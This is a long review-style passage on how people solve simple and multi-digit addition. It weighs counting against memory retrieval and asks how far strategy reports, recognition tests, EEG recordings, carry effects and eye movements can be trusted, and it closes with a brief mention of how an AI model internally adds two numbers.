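Adults have practised 3 + 2 for so long that researchers cannot observe how they came to solve it quickly. Letter arithmetic, in which A + 2 = C, is new to them, and they solve it at first by counting through the alphabet. In 1991 Logan and Klapp trained eight people for twelve sessions on adding 2, 3, 4 or 5 to letters. The extra response time for each unit added fell from 486 to 45 milliseconds, and Logan and Klapp concluded that people had stopped counting and begun to remember the answers.

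In *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks Favors Counting over Retrieval Models*, Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues noticed that the slope had fallen partly because people became unexpectedly quick at adding 5, the largest number in the set. Without those problems, they estimated the final slope at about 125 milliseconds, roughly the time it takes to recite one letter of the alphabet. They repeated the training with 19 students, who each solved 12,000 problems over 25 sessions. The final slope was 108 milliseconds with all problems and 217 without the +5 problems. Six of the students never became faster at adding 5 than at adding 4, and their final slope was 265 milliseconds.

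When the researchers added +6 problems in a second experiment, those became the ones people solved unexpectedly fast. The researchers agreed with Logan and Klapp that people deliberately memorise the problems that take longest to count. They argued that for the other problems, practice speeds up counting but does not replace it.

The experiment shows that people can keep counting even after a great deal of practice, and that averaging over all problems can hide this, as it hid the mixture of strategies in Siegler's study. It does not show that counting can become unnoticeable. At 217 milliseconds per letter, the students had ample time to notice that they were counting, and the theory's proposed speedup from there to 20 or 47 milliseconds remains untested. Three people in the second experiment also had flat times almost from the start, which suggests that some adults do begin to remember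 very early. The researchers left them out because the study was about what happens to counting.

### Children and teenagers

If adults' fast counting grows out of children's slow counting, the slope should shrink gradually with age. In *Ten-year-old children strategies in mental addition*, Thevenot, Barrouillet and colleagues (2016) found a pattern in ten-year-olds much like the adults', but steeper. In *The development of simple addition problem solving in children*, Poletti, Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and colleagues (2023) tested 98 children across a wider range of ages on sums up to 10, leaving doubles and problems containing a 1 out of the analysis. When both numbers were between 2 and 4, the slope was 282 milliseconds at ages 8 to 9, 155 at ages 10 to 12 and 98 at ages 13 to 15. On problems with a number above 4, response times did not rise with the sum at any age.

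A count that gradually speeds up would produce this, but so could a mixture of slow counting and remembering. If the teenagers counted as slowly as the youngest children on 35% of trials and remembered the answer on the rest, their average slope would be 0.35 × 282, or about 99 milliseconds. One teenager had a slope of 637 milliseconds, so at least some of them were still counting slowly. The flat times on larger problems are evidence against a mixture being the whole explanation, unless children remember 6 + 3 more reliably than 4 + 3.

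Poletti and colleagues think that children memorise some addition problems, for the same reason that people memorise the longest problems in letter arithmetic. The youngest children were faster on 5 + 2 than on 4 + 3, though the sums are equal. The min strategy would also explain this, since it takes two counts for 5 + 2 and three for 4 + 3. Among the problems with a number above 4, children of every age were quickest on those that add up to exactly 10, which supports Chen and Campbell's view that these problems are special.

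When the same children saw the plus sign early, only the oldest group answered faster, by 74 milliseconds on the small problems and by a statistically unreliable 28 milliseconds on the larger ones. Poletti and colleagues concluded that counting becomes automatic at around 13, and that steps shorter than about 100 milliseconds do not reach consciousness. But the oldest group had only 23 children, and the difference between 74 and 28 milliseconds was not reliable either. The 100-millisecond limit is just the average slope of the group in which the sign first helped. The experiments recorded times and errors but no strategy reports, so they cannot show which steps the teenagers noticed.

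Newer findings about the plateau conflict. According to Poletti and colleagues, *Developmental changes in size effects for simple tie and non-tie addition problems* (Bagnoud, Dewi and colleagues, 2021) found level times for sums of 8, 9 and 10 as early as first grade. Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, tested 61 first and sixth graders and found that times rose with problem size in both grades, except that the rise for doubles had disappeared by sixth grade. They judged this inconsistent with a separate method for very small additions and thought a gradual change from calculation to retrieval fitted better. Their sixth graders were slightly younger than the age at which Poletti and colleagues believe counting becomes automatic, so the study is better evidence about the boundary at four than about whether adults count without noticing.

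### Comparing addition with multiplication

Multiplication is a useful comparison because researchers broadly agree that adults remember the answers to single-digit problems. *Fact retrieval or compacted counting in arithmetic* (2022) reports electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of brain activity from 40 adults as they solved single-digit additions and multiplications. If people count to solve very small additions, their brain activity should differ from their activity during very small multiplications. In all three frequency bands examined, the evidence favoured similar activity over different activity. Excluding problems containing a 1 strengthened this evidence in two of the bands.

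The result supports retrieval, and it is stronger evidence than a failure to find a difference because the analysis directly compared the evidence for similarity with the evidence for difference. The measure was also sensitive enough to distinguish trials on which people reported retrieval from trials on which they reported a procedure. But people had noticed those procedures, which probably lasted much longer than the proposed fast count. A count that takes a quarter of a second and uses the familiar number sequence might look much more like retrieval on this measure.

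On balance, the evidence does not establish that adults count without noticing. The levelling-off above four is hard to explain with theories of retrieval, but the lack of transfer from practice and the similarity to multiplication both favour memory. People may also differ, as the 15 students with flat times suggest, in which case neither account would hold for everyone.

### What "I remembered" can mean

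Even if Chen and Campbell are right, the dispute matters for strategy reports, because a person who says "I just knew it" reports only that they noticed no steps. On Ericsson and Simon's account, retrieval and a fully automatic count would both leave only the problem and its answer in working memory, so no wording of the question could help people tell them apart.

The instructions can add to the ambiguity. Uittenhove and colleagues explained retrieval to their students as "you remember the answer that comes spontaneously to your mind". A student who counted quickly to 5 without noticing, and was aware only of the answer, would sensibly choose that description. The student would have described the experience accurately but reported the wrong method.

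People might also infer that they remembered an answer because it came quickly, which is the kind of inference Nisbett and Wilson described. Someone who believes that remembering is fast and calculating is slow could say "I remembered" after every answer that came within a second and "I worked it out" after the rest. All of this person's reported retrievals would be fast, whatever method had produced the answers.

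No study has yet shown that adults judge by speed whether they retrieved the answer to a small sum, and the existing data fit several explanations. Uittenhove and colleagues found a correlation of −.90, across all additions except doubles, between how often students reported retrieving an answer and how long the problem took. Accurate reports would produce this correlation, because retrieval is usually faster than calculation, but so would reports based on speed. Among sums up to 10, the correlation shrank to −.25. Students reported retrieval equally often, on 85% of trials, for sums to 3 and for sums to 10, although the larger sums took about 200 milliseconds longer. They were therefore not judging by fine differences in speed, but they could have used a rough limit of about a second, which would not have separated the two groups of sums.

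A fast response time adds little to a report of retrieval. If people say "I remembered" because they noticed no steps, they will say it after a fast count as well as after real retrieval, and the times will be similar. If they say it because the answer came quickly, the report only reflects the speed that the response time already measures. Uittenhove and colleagues call the agreement between speed and report a "misleading convergence" that led psychologists to accept retrieval without looking further.

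Changes in response time from one problem to the next are a better check, because people are unlikely to notice that 4 + 3 took them 200 milliseconds longer than 2 + 1. If times stayed flat across the trials on which people said they remembered the answer, that would support their reports. If times rise, the reports could still be right, since competition between memories can also slow retrieval, but they are not enough on their own to establish how people found the answers. Asking people to choose between remembering and calculating before they answer, as in the experiments with 45 × 27, would keep them from using their speed to judge which they had done, but it would not reveal counting that they never notice.

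Reports of retrieval can still separate trials on which people noticed themselves calculating from trials on which they did not. The large differences in speed between those groups suggest that the distinction is real. LeFevre and colleagues' students reported retrieving about 80% of multiplications, which is best read as the share they solved without noticing any steps. The share they recalled from memory may differ, and for very small additions, researchers still don't know how many answers come from memory.

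## Memory tests and brain recordings as further checks

The size of the numbers in a problem affects both how long people take and whether they say they calculated, so response times and strategy reports can agree even if neither shows which method people used. In *Efficiency of arithmetic procedures modulates the problem-size effect in subtraction*, Núñez-Peña, Colomé and Tubau point out that response times and errors cannot show whether people are slower on large problems because they calculate more often, retrieve answers more slowly or take longer over each calculation.

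Researchers have therefore looked for a third measure that depends on the method a person used but not on what they say or how fast they answer. They have tested people's memory for the numbers in the problem and recorded their brain activity.

### Recognising the numbers afterwards

Thevenot, Fanget and Fayol introduced the memory test in *Retrieval or nonretrieval strategies in mental arithmetic?* in 2007, partly in response to Kirk and Ashcraft's doubts about verbal reports. Someone adding 37 and 28 might split them into 30 + 7 and 20 + 8, hold 50 in mind while adding 7 and 8, and then add 15. Their attention moves from the original numbers to the parts and partial results, so their memory of 37 and 28 should weaken. Recalling an answer involves none of these steps, so people who are slow to recognise the original numbers afterwards have probably calculated.

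In the first experiment, 57 students saw the numbers one at a time and pressed a key to move on. If they saw "Addition", then 9, 4 and 13, for example, they had to judge whether 13 was the sum of 9 and 4. On a third of trials, they then saw another number, such as 5, and had to say whether it had been one of the first two. Because most trials ended without this question, students had little reason to memorise the numbers deliberately.

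Recognition might be slow for reasons unrelated to calculation, such as the size of the numbers. The students therefore also did a comparison task with the same pairs, judging whether a third number lay between the first two. This task requires remembering both numbers but not breaking them up.

| Numbers | Example | Recognition time after adding | Recognition time after comparing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
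| Small: one digit, sum up to 10 | 6 and 3 | 1,180 ms | 1,127 ms | 53 ms |
| Medium: one digit, sum of 12 or more | 9 and 4 | 1,358 ms | 1,157 ms | 201 ms |
| Large: two digits, with a carry | 28 and 13 | 1,562 ms | 1,185 ms | 377 ms |

The difference for small numbers was not statistically reliable, but the other two differences were. Thevenot and colleagues concluded that the students remembered the answers to small sums and calculated at least some of the medium ones, as LeFevre's group had inferred from verbal reports. The result for small sums does not help settle the dispute over fast counting, because the small pairs all included a number above 4, and both sides expect people to retrieve the answers to such sums from memory.

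Addition took slightly longer than comparison, but the timing of the second number counts against the idea that students just had more time to forget. They apparently did the sum while that number was still on the screen. The recognition question came an average of 1.15 seconds after it disappeared, compared with 1.40 seconds in the comparison task. Yet after adding, students had more trouble recognising the second number than the first.

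A second experiment compared 17 students who were skilled at arithmetic with 17 who were less skilled. The less skilled students took 195 milliseconds longer to recognise a number after medium additions than after comparisons, while the skilled students took no longer. Thevenot and colleagues inferred that skilled people remember these answers, because if they had merely calculated faster, they should still have had some trouble recognising the numbers. The evidence for a difference between the groups was not strong, since the test of whether their overall patterns differed fell just short of statistical significance.

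The test avoids reactivity because nobody has to describe a method. But it compares average times, so it cannot show how a person solved a particular problem. The averages can also hide a mixture of strategies, as they did with Siegler's children.

### The cost of switching tasks

People are often slower to start a new task after a difficult one, even if the tasks are unrelated. Metcalfe and his adviser, Jamie Campbell, suspected that this switch cost explained the slow recognition, since 28 + 13 is much harder than deciding whether a number lies between 28 and 13. They repeated the first experiment with 24 students, but on some trials the final question was whether a new number was odd or even. Answering that doesn't require remembering the earlier numbers, so weakened memory should make no difference.

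Students took 390 milliseconds longer to recognise a number after large additions than after large comparisons, and 162 milliseconds longer to judge whether a number was odd or even. If switching tasks adds the same delay to both questions, it accounts for 162 of the 390 milliseconds, or about 40%, leaving about 60% that could come from the effect of calculating on memory. Switching alone also does not readily explain why the recognition delay was much greater for the second number (631 milliseconds) than for the first (140). Metcalfe later suggested that an early switch might interrupt the storing of the second number, but did not test this.

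The medium sums are a bigger problem for the test. In this experiment, students recognised numbers about as quickly after medium additions as after medium comparisons. Metcalfe and Campbell pointed out that their students found these sums almost as easy as the small ones. Even so, the test gave a clear sign of calculation only for sums such as 28 + 13, which hardly anyone would claim to know by heart.

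Thevenot, Castel and colleagues (2015) replied with three experiments in *Identifying strategies in arithmetic with the operand recognition paradigm*. They inserted another task between the problem and the recognition question, so that switching to recognition should be equally hard whether people had just added or compared numbers. Recognition was still slower after addition, and they concluded that most of the effect comes from strategy. This answers the objection about switching well, but leaves open whether struggling to remember an answer could also take attention away from the original numbers and weaken memory for them.

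### When recognition and reports disagree

In two further experiments, Metcalfe and Campbell collected both measures on the same trials. People solved single-digit additions and multiplications aloud, answered a recognition question on half of the trials, and then said whether they had remembered the answer, counted or transformed the problem. In the second experiment, 24 people reported using procedures rather than memory on 24% of additions and 8% of multiplications. Recognition took about as long after addition (1,032 milliseconds) as after multiplication (1,039 milliseconds), although it should have been slower after addition if it depended on strategy.

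Metcalfe and Campbell called this a basic failure of the memory test. However, the multiplications were harder, taking 1,372 milliseconds on average compared with 1,206 for the additions. That difficulty could have hidden the effect of the extra procedures used for addition.

To separate the two, they compared small additions that people said they had calculated with large multiplications that they said they had remembered. Answer times were similar, at 1,519 milliseconds for the additions and 1,607 for the multiplications. Recognition took 1,286 milliseconds after the calculated additions and 1,102 after the remembered multiplications. This is some of the best evidence from the memory test that reports are accurate. People could not have produced the difference by labelling their slower answers "calculated", because the remembered answers were, if anything, slower. But only 15 people had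 enough trials of both kinds to be included, and the calculated and remembered problems also used different operations.

On trials where people said they had remembered the answer, Metcalfe and Campbell also found slower recognition after the kinds of problem that took longer to answer, with correlations of .78 and .92 in the two experiments. They took this as a sign of switch costs, but the same pattern would also appear if people had calculated some of the answers to harder problems that they reported remembering.

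The memory test and verbal reports also conflicted in subtraction. Thevenot, Castel and colleagues (2010) used both to study adults' strategies in *Mental subtraction in high- and lower skilled arithmetic problem solvers*. On medium problems such as 11 − 7, less skilled adults recognized the numbers more slowly after subtracting them than after comparing them, but skilled adults did not. This suggested that the skilled adults had remembered the answers. Yet when people later solved the same problems and described their methods, both groups reported using procedures about equally often. Thevenot's group concluded that the memory test is more sensitive than verbal reports.

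Núñez-Peña and colleagues interpreted the results differently. The less skilled adults had reported more counting and decomposition, which fill memory with extra numbers, while the skilled adults had reported procedures that use less memory. Both groups may therefore have described their methods correctly, and the test may have failed to detect the procedures that use less memory. In their own subtraction study, skilled and less skilled people reported the same strategies and were equally fast when they reported retrieval, but the skilled group was better at procedures. This result fits their interpretation, which also casts doubt on the earlier conclusion that skilled students remember the answers to medium additions.

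### Brain rhythms and reported strategies

EEG recordings, made through electrodes on the scalp, contain rhythms of different speeds. Researchers measure how much each one strengthens or weakens while a person works on a problem:

change = 100% × (A − R) / R

R is the rhythm's strength before the problem appears, and A is its average strength from when the problem appears until just before the answer. A rhythm that goes from 10 units to 12 has risen by 20%. Two rhythms matter for arithmetic. Theta, at about 3 to 6 cycles a second, tends to strengthen when people recall something from memory. Alpha, at about 8 to 13 cycles a second, tends to weaken when a task takes more effort.

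Grabner and De Smedt (2012), in *Oscillatory EEG Correlates of Arithmetic Strategies*, summarise a study they published the year before. Adults solved small and large additions and subtractions, and after each one said whether they had remembered the answer or used a procedure. Theta activity rose more on the left side of the head when they reported remembering the answer, and alpha activity fell more on both sides when they reported using a procedure. Small and large problems differed in the same ways, so these results alone don't rule out problem size as the cause.

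Grabner and De Smedt therefore held size constant by looking only at large problems. Theta was higher when people said they had remembered the answer than when they said they had calculated it. Among problems with the same reported strategy, size made no difference to the rhythms. The reports therefore predicted brain activity better than dividing the problems into small and large did. The reports may still have partly reflected difficulty, since some large problems are easier than others and people probably remember the answers to the easier ones more often.

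The 2012 study used training to change which strategy people were likely to use. Twenty adults practised ten multiplications of a two-digit by a one-digit number on two days, in 15 rounds a day. They also practised ten problems in which they had to work out the number of faces on a solid shape. The next day they solved these problems and unpractised ones of matched size and difficulty. They reported remembering the answers to 50% of the trained multiplications and 9% of the untrained ones. For the shape problems, the percentages were 94% and 35%.

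Across both tasks, theta rose by 18.5% on trained problems and 11.0% on untrained ones, while the slower part of the alpha range fell by 2.7% on trained problems and 11.5% on untrained ones. The size of the numbers cannot explain these differences, since the researchers decided which problems people practised. Familiarity might explain them, because practice also makes a problem look familiar and take less effort. The training effect on theta was strongest on the right side of the head, whereas the earlier study had linked reported retrieval to the left. Grabner and De Smedt attribute this discrepancy to the shape problems.

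The length of the trials could also have affected theta, because Grabner and De Smedt averaged it over the whole time a person spent on a problem. Suppose theta rises by 40% for half a second whenever a problem appears and then returns to normal. The average rise would be 20% for an answer that takes one second and 10% for one that takes two, however the person solved the problem. The 2012 figures fit this pattern. Trained problems took 1.47 seconds and untrained ones 2.47, and in both cases the percentage rise in theta multiplied by the time in seconds is about 27. That may be a coincidence, and the 2011 result counts against trial length as the explanation. Large problems normally take longer to calculate than small ones, yet theta did not differ between them when people reported procedures for both.

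### Recordings from fourth graders

*Oscillatory electroencephalographic patterns of arithmetic problem solving in fourth graders* (Brunner, Koren and colleagues, 2021) reports similar rhythms in 31 children who solved subtractions and multiplications. Theta rose by 22.0% on trials classed as retrieval and by 11.1% on those classed as procedures, and alpha was lower during procedures.

However, the researchers kept only small problems that children said they had remembered and large ones they said they had calculated. They discarded 148 small problems that children reported calculating and 144 large ones they reported remembering. Only the discarded trials could have shown whether the rhythms followed the reports or the size of the problem. The study therefore shows that children's rhythms resemble adults', but does not test the reports separately from problem size.

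Children were equally fast on the multiplications and subtractions they said they had remembered, but theta was higher for multiplication, which raises a question about the reports. Brunner and colleagues suggest that the children may have worked out some of these subtractions with quick procedures and wrongly reported remembering them. Or the brain may store subtraction facts differently from multiplication facts, in which case the reports could all be true.

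Brunner and colleagues adapted their problems from a study by Polspoel and colleagues, who used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI tracks changes in the blood to locate brain activity more precisely than EEG can. First, 26 fourth graders solved 100 subtractions and multiplications and said how they had solved each one. They then solved the same problems in a scanner. When they solved problems for which they had reported procedures, they showed more activity in parts of the frontal lobes and in the intraparietal sulci, grooves near the top of the brain that earlier studies had linked to calculation. When they solved problems they had reported remembering, they showed more activity in several other areas, including the angular gyrus, which earlier studies had linked to recalling arithmetic facts.

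The reports described an earlier attempt at each problem, and some children may have changed methods by the time of the scan. Such changes would normally reduce the difference between the two groups of problems, so it is encouraging that the researchers still found one. But the children had probably remembered the answers to the easier problems, so difficulty could explain some of the difference.

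### Whether ratings predict speed better than number size

Nadja Tschentscher and Olaf Hauk compared reports with number size as measures of difficulty in *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects in arithmetic*. Adults solved additions and multiplications with one- and two-digit numbers, pressing a button as soon as they had the answer. They then said whether they had already known it or had needed one, two, three or more steps. Number size can be a poor guide to difficulty because people use shortcuts. For example, 9 × 6 may be easier than 8 × 6 for someone who works out 10 × 6 − 6.

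For addition, the ratings explained 23% of the variance in response times that the sum of the two numbers left unexplained, while the sum explained 10% of the variance that the ratings left unexplained. For multiplication, the figures were 22% and 17%, which did not differ reliably. When Tschentscher and Hauk used the product of the numbers instead of the sum, the ratings again explained more for addition but not for multiplication.

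They also tested how well response times could separate trials reported as retrieval from those reported as procedures. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen retrieval trial is faster than a randomly chosen procedure trial, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result was 0.86 for reported strategy, compared with 0.78 when the same measure was used to separate one-digit problems from those with larger numbers.

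These results make ratings a useful measure of difficulty, which is what Tschentscher and Hauk wanted for brain research. In an earlier fMRI study, they found that apparent differences between addition and multiplication disappeared once they defined difficulty by ratings. The results are weaker as a test of accuracy, because people gave the rating after answering and could have based it on how long they had taken.

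Tschentscher and Hauk also excluded two of their 21 participants, who never reported retrieval even though their response times were ordinary. The researchers assumed that these two had misunderstood the scale, which may be true, but excluding them removed the reports that matched response times least well. The average intelligence of the remaining 19 was well above normal, and less skilled people might give less useful ratings.

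### Labelling trials without relying on reports

Brain recordings cannot fully validate strategy reports if researchers used those reports, or problem size, to decide what retrieval looks like in the brain. Suppose everyone said "I remembered" after an easy problem, whatever they had done. Researchers would find a pattern of brain activity that accompanies easy problems and label it retrieval. Every later match between that pattern and a report would then seem to confirm the report. This is less of a worry for the theta rhythm, because language research linked it to memory without using arithmetic. But theta may also respond to other things that make a problem easy.

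Researchers could assign strategies to people so that the strategy labels do not depend on verbal reports. The choice/no-choice method allows this, but people cannot always use an assigned strategy. To help with this, researchers could train one group to memorise the answers to a set of problems and another to use a procedure on the same set, until both groups were equally fast. A difference in brain activity between the groups could not then come from problem size or speed, and researchers could check whether it predicted which strategy people reported when they were free to choose.

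None of these studies controlled which strategy people used. Grabner and De Smedt came closest in 2012 by choosing which problems people practised, but people still chose their own methods, and they reported using procedures on about half of the trained multiplications. The recordings from children and Tschentscher and Hauk's test used no assigned or trained strategies. Thevenot and colleagues did include one group of problems that could be labelled as calculated without a verbal report, because almost no one knows the answer to a problem like 28 + 13 by heart.

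Metcalfe suggests also using the memory test to look for evidence of a particular procedure. Someone who solves 28 + 13 as 28 + 10 + 3 has to think of 10, which is not in the problem. If 10 then appears in the recognition question, that person should be slower to reject it than someone who used another method, or may wrongly say they saw it.

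## Carrying in people's reports and response times

Someone who has just solved a two-digit sum such as 36 + 59 almost certainly calculated the answer, but may report the steps in the wrong order. These sums usually take several seconds, which on Ericsson and Simon's account gives people time to notice intermediate results and report them.

### Two ways to solve 36 + 59

The written method taught in schools runs from right to left. For 36 + 59, the person adds 6 and 9 to get 15, keeps the 5 and carries the ten, then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get nine tens. Someone working from left to right adds 30 + 50 = 80, then 6 + 9 = 15, and combines the two to get 95. The table compares this sum with 36 + 52, which needs no carry.

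| | Right to left | Left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Steps for 36 + 52 | 6 + 2 = 8, then 3 + 5 = 8 | 30 + 50 = 80, 6 + 2 = 8, then 80 + 8 = 88 |
| Steps for 36 + 59 | 6 + 9 = 15, carry 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | 30 + 50 = 80, 6 + 9 = 15, then 80 + 15 = 95 |
| Answer to 36 + 59 if the extra ten is lost | 85 | 85 |
| Known after the first step of 36 + 59 | The answer ends in 5 | The answer is between 80 and 98 |

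People have to handle the extra ten in either method, so they should be slower and less accurate on 36 + 59 than on 36 + 52. Psychologists call this difference the carry effect. It shows that people calculate with the separate digits in some way, but not which of the two methods they use. Answering 85 to 36 + 59 doesn't show this either, since a person can drop the ten from 15 in both methods. The methods differ in what the person knows partway through the calculation.

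The carry effect is also easy to overestimate. A sum needs a carry only when its units add up to ten or more, so carry problems nearly always contain a harder single-digit sum than problems without a carry. *Word problems*, a review of research on arithmetic problems told as stories, illustrates the effect with 14 + 9, which takes people longer than 11 + 12 although both make 23. But 4 + 9 is harder than 1 + 2 even without any tens to add.

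Larger units also matter among problems that all need a carry. *Categorical and continuous*, a study of brain activity during addition, describes earlier work by Klein and colleagues in which times and errors rose with the sum of the units. People found 24 + 37 easier than 17 + 39, because 4 + 7 makes only 11 and 7 + 9 makes 16. To measure the effect of the carry itself, researchers have to separate it from the difficulty of adding the units.

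### A formula with a term for the carry

In *A Componential Model for Mental Addition*, Widaman, Geary and colleagues (1989) tried to do this by splitting the response time into parts. They showed 23 undergraduates 800 sums with answers filled in, and the students pressed one of two buttons to mark each one true or false. The problems came in four equally common types: two single digits, a single digit and a two-digit number, two two-digit numbers, and three single digits. Each sum appeared once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one.

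For two two-digit numbers, the equation that fitted best was, in milliseconds,

time = 798 + 158 × (digits read) + 10.71 × (product of the units) + 245 × (carry) + 7.52 × (product of the tens) + 113 × (false) + 53 × (digits reread)

Here "carry" is 1 if the student has to carry and 0 otherwise, and "false" is 1 if the answer shown is wrong. The last term allows for students reading a wrong digit in the answer twice. The equation explained 84% of the variance in the average times for these problems. A single equation for all 600 problems with two numbers explained 90% and estimated the time for a carry at 205 milliseconds.

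Widaman and colleagues' model explains why the time to add 6 and 9 might depend on 6 × 9. They pictured memory for sums as a square addition table, with one number along each side and the answers inside. In this model, when a person reads 6 + 9, activation spreads from the corner at 0 + 0 until it reaches the answer, covering a rectangle of 6 by 9. If activation spreads at a constant rate, the time is proportional to the rectangle's area, which is 54 for 6 + 9 and 15 for 3 + 5.

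For 36 + 59 = 95, the equation gives a response time of about 2.7 seconds. Finding 6 + 9 accounts for nearly 0.6 seconds of this, more than twice as much as the carry.

The estimate of 245 milliseconds for a carry depends on how the rest of the calculation is modelled. When Widaman and colleagues replaced the products with the smaller digit in each column, as in a counting model, the equation still explained 82% of the variance, but the estimate for a carry rose to 352 milliseconds. The data are therefore better evidence that a carry takes a few tenths of a second than they are for any exact value. The estimated time to read one digit is also uncertain. It rose from 53 milliseconds in sums of two single digits to 167 in sums of two two-digit numbers, and the researchers acknowledged that this unexplained increase might count against their theory.

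### What wrong answers reveal about order

Widaman and colleagues assumed in their equation that students add the units first, and did not test it against a model in which people add whole numbers. But the wrong answers provide some evidence about order. For two-digit sums, half were off by 1 or 2 and half by 10. A student working from right to left can reject 36 + 59 = 96 after reading only three digits, because 6 + 9 ends in 5, not 6. To reject 85, the same student has to carry and add the tens. The equation includes this early stop, and gives about 2.0 seconds for rejecting 96 and nearly 3 for rejecting 85.

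The wrong last digit in 96 would not help someone working from left to right, because they add the units last. The large weight on the number of digits read therefore suggests that the students, on average, checked the units first. But comparing last digits is a useful shortcut when the answer is already on the screen, and the same students might start with the tens when they have to produce an answer themselves.

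The times were also averaged over all 23 students, so they could hide a mixture of methods, as the averages did in Siegler's study of children. Widaman and colleagues identified this as a problem for later research. Their data show that carrying adds time, but they did not ask the students how they had solved the sums, so the data cannot show whether the people who report carrying are the ones who take the extra time.

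### Children who explain their method

To find that out, researchers need to sort the times by both the reported method and whether the problem requires a carry. In subtraction, the equivalent of carrying is borrowing. A child solving 45 − 29 from right to left cannot take 9 from 5, so the child borrows a ten, takes 9 from 15 to get 6, and then takes 2 tens from the remaining 3.

In *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, Sara Caviola and colleagues found that Italian third and fifth graders were much slower and less accurate when subtraction required borrowing. In the first experiment, 155 children described their method in their own words. Those given problems with borrowing took 19 seconds on average and got 82% right, while those given problems without it took 9 seconds and got 91% right. In the second experiment, 175 other children chose their method from a list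 of four. They took 17 seconds on average and got 68% right with borrowing, compared with 9 seconds and 87% without it.

Children most often reported working from right to left. In the first experiment, 93% of third graders and 77% of fifth graders reported this method at least once, while 33% of third graders and 61% of fifth graders reported working from left to right. But Caviola and colleagues did not break down the times by reported method, so the results cannot show whether borrowing slowed the children who reported working from right to left more than the others. Borrowing problems also add work for a child who goes from left to right. On 45 − 29, for example, the child takes 20 from 40 and then has to deal with 5 − 9. Each child received only problems with borrowing or only problems without it, so the results also cannot show how much borrowing slowed an individual child.

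A French study of addition came closer to the necessary comparison. It gave 96 two-digit sums to 33 third graders and 33 fifth graders, who explained their method after each one. When children said they had added the units first, they took 10.9 seconds on easier sums, which totaled less than 100, and 15.9 seconds on harder ones, which totaled more than 100 and required a carry into the hundreds. Their error rate rose from 12% to 23%.

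Children who reported the school method were therefore slower on the sums that should take longer with it. However, the harder sums also had larger numbers, so carrying may account for only part of the five seconds. The researchers did not give separate times for children who said they had started with the tens. If those children slowed down just as much, the result would not indicate whether the two groups had used different methods.

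The two kinds of report were also very similar. For 12 + 46, the researchers recorded one method if the child described adding 2 and 6 and then 10 and 40, and the other if the child described these steps in reverse order. They did not record whether the child had carried a ten into the next column or combined two partial sums at the end. A child who remembered the right steps but mentioned them in the wrong order would have been misclassified.

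Some children may have reported the order they were taught rather than the order they used. French schools teach the units-first method in first and second grade, and third graders reported it on 83% of problems, compared with 46% for fifth graders. The younger children may well have used it more, having just learned it. But a child who was unsure could also have described the method they had been taught, the kind of plausible guess that worried Nisbett and Wilson. The sum stayed on the screen during the explanation, so children could easily work through it again, starting with the units.

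People sometimes report a third method, in which they split only one of the numbers, solving 36 + 59 as 36 + 50 = 86 and then 86 + 9 = 95. Lemaire and Callies, in *Children’s strategies in complex arithmetic*, compared this method with splitting both numbers, among adults and children in third, fifth and seventh grade. In addition, people split both numbers more often than just one, but in subtraction they used the two methods equally often. Splitting only one number doesn't avoid the extra ten, because 86 + 9 passes 90.

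### Adults who avoid the carry

Adults can avoid carrying by choosing a suitable method. To solve 59 + 63, for example, they can add 60 and 63 and take away 1. Ashkenazi and Najjar (2018), in *Non-adaptive strategy selection in adults with high mathematical anxiety*, found that students often report doing so. They gave 48 two-digit sums to 48 students in Jerusalem and asked after each one how they had solved it. About half the students had scored high on a questionnaire about mathematics anxiety.

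| | Less anxious students | More anxious students |
|---|---|---|
| Average time without a carry from the units | 5.1 s | 7.0 s |
| Average time with a carry from the units | 6.9 s | 10.9 s |
| Reported adding units first, without a carry | 74% | 74% |
| Reported adding units first, with a carry | 50% | 27% |

Both groups were slower when they had to carry, and the more anxious students slowed down about twice as much. Both groups reported using the units-first method less often on those sums. Across all students, reports of rounding one of the numbers up rose from about 2% of sums without carrying to about 21% of sums with it. The more anxious students said they pictured the sum written in columns on 20% of carry problems, compared with 5% for the others. Picturing columns probably also involves adding the units first, so the real fall in the units-first method may be smaller than the table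 shows.

If people switch methods when they see a carry coming, as these reports suggest, the extra 1.8 or 3.9 seconds partly reflects the difference between methods, not just the time needed to carry. That would help explain why it far exceeds Widaman and colleagues' estimate.

Ashkenazi and Najjar did not give response times for each method people reported. Such times could also have been biased, because the people who kept adding units first on carry problems may have been the ones who found carrying easy. The choice/no-choice method would correct this bias.

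### Where people look

Researchers have combined that method with eye-movement recordings, which, unlike response times, give evidence about the order in which people process the digits. Green, Lemaire and Dufau, in *Eye movement correlates of younger and older adults’ strategies for complex addition*, asked younger and older adults to add pairs of three-digit numbers, such as 519 + 461. On some trials people had to start with the units, on others with the hundreds, and on the rest they chose between the two strategies and said which they had used.

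People looked longer at the units when they had to start with the units, and longer at the hundreds when they had to start with the hundreds. When they could choose the method, their eye movements matched the one they reported. This supports the reports more strongly than a carry effect could, because the two methods predict different eye movements and the assigned trials showed what each pattern looks like. The difference between the methods was clearer in younger adults than in older ones. The evidence is weaker for a single trial, since someone may look at the hundreds for a long time for other reasons.

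In 1994, Verschaffel and three colleagues gave children a simpler task, adding three single digits such as 3 + 9 + 4, and found that the children looked at the numbers in the order they later reported adding them.

Goettfried and Zamarian (2025) report in *Looking into the Calculating Mind*, a review of eye-tracking research, that people in the experiment with three-digit numbers chose to start with the units more often when the sum required more carries. This was generally the slower method, so part of the carry effect may come from a change of method, as it may have among the Jerusalem students. But the change went in the opposite direction. The Jerusalem students could round a number up to avoid the carry, while people in the eye-tracking experiment had only two methods to choose from, and neither avoided it.

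Researchers can directly record the order in which people work through a sum on paper. In *Strategies for written additions in adults* (2015), adults solved two-digit additions on a graphics tablet, which recorded where on the problem they started and how long they waited before starting. These recordings could show that a person's report about a single written sum is false, but people may use a different order when they add in their heads.

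### Rejecting answers that are far off

A person can reject 36 + 59 = 135 almost without adding, because two numbers below 60 cannot add up to more than 120. Ashcraft and Stazyk showed in 1981 that people reject answers far from the true sum faster than near misses. Psychologists call this the split effect, after the distance, or split, between the answer shown and the correct one. A natural explanation is that people estimate the answer while also calculating it exactly. Claude 3.5 Haiku internally combined an approximate pathway with a more exact one to add 36 and 59.

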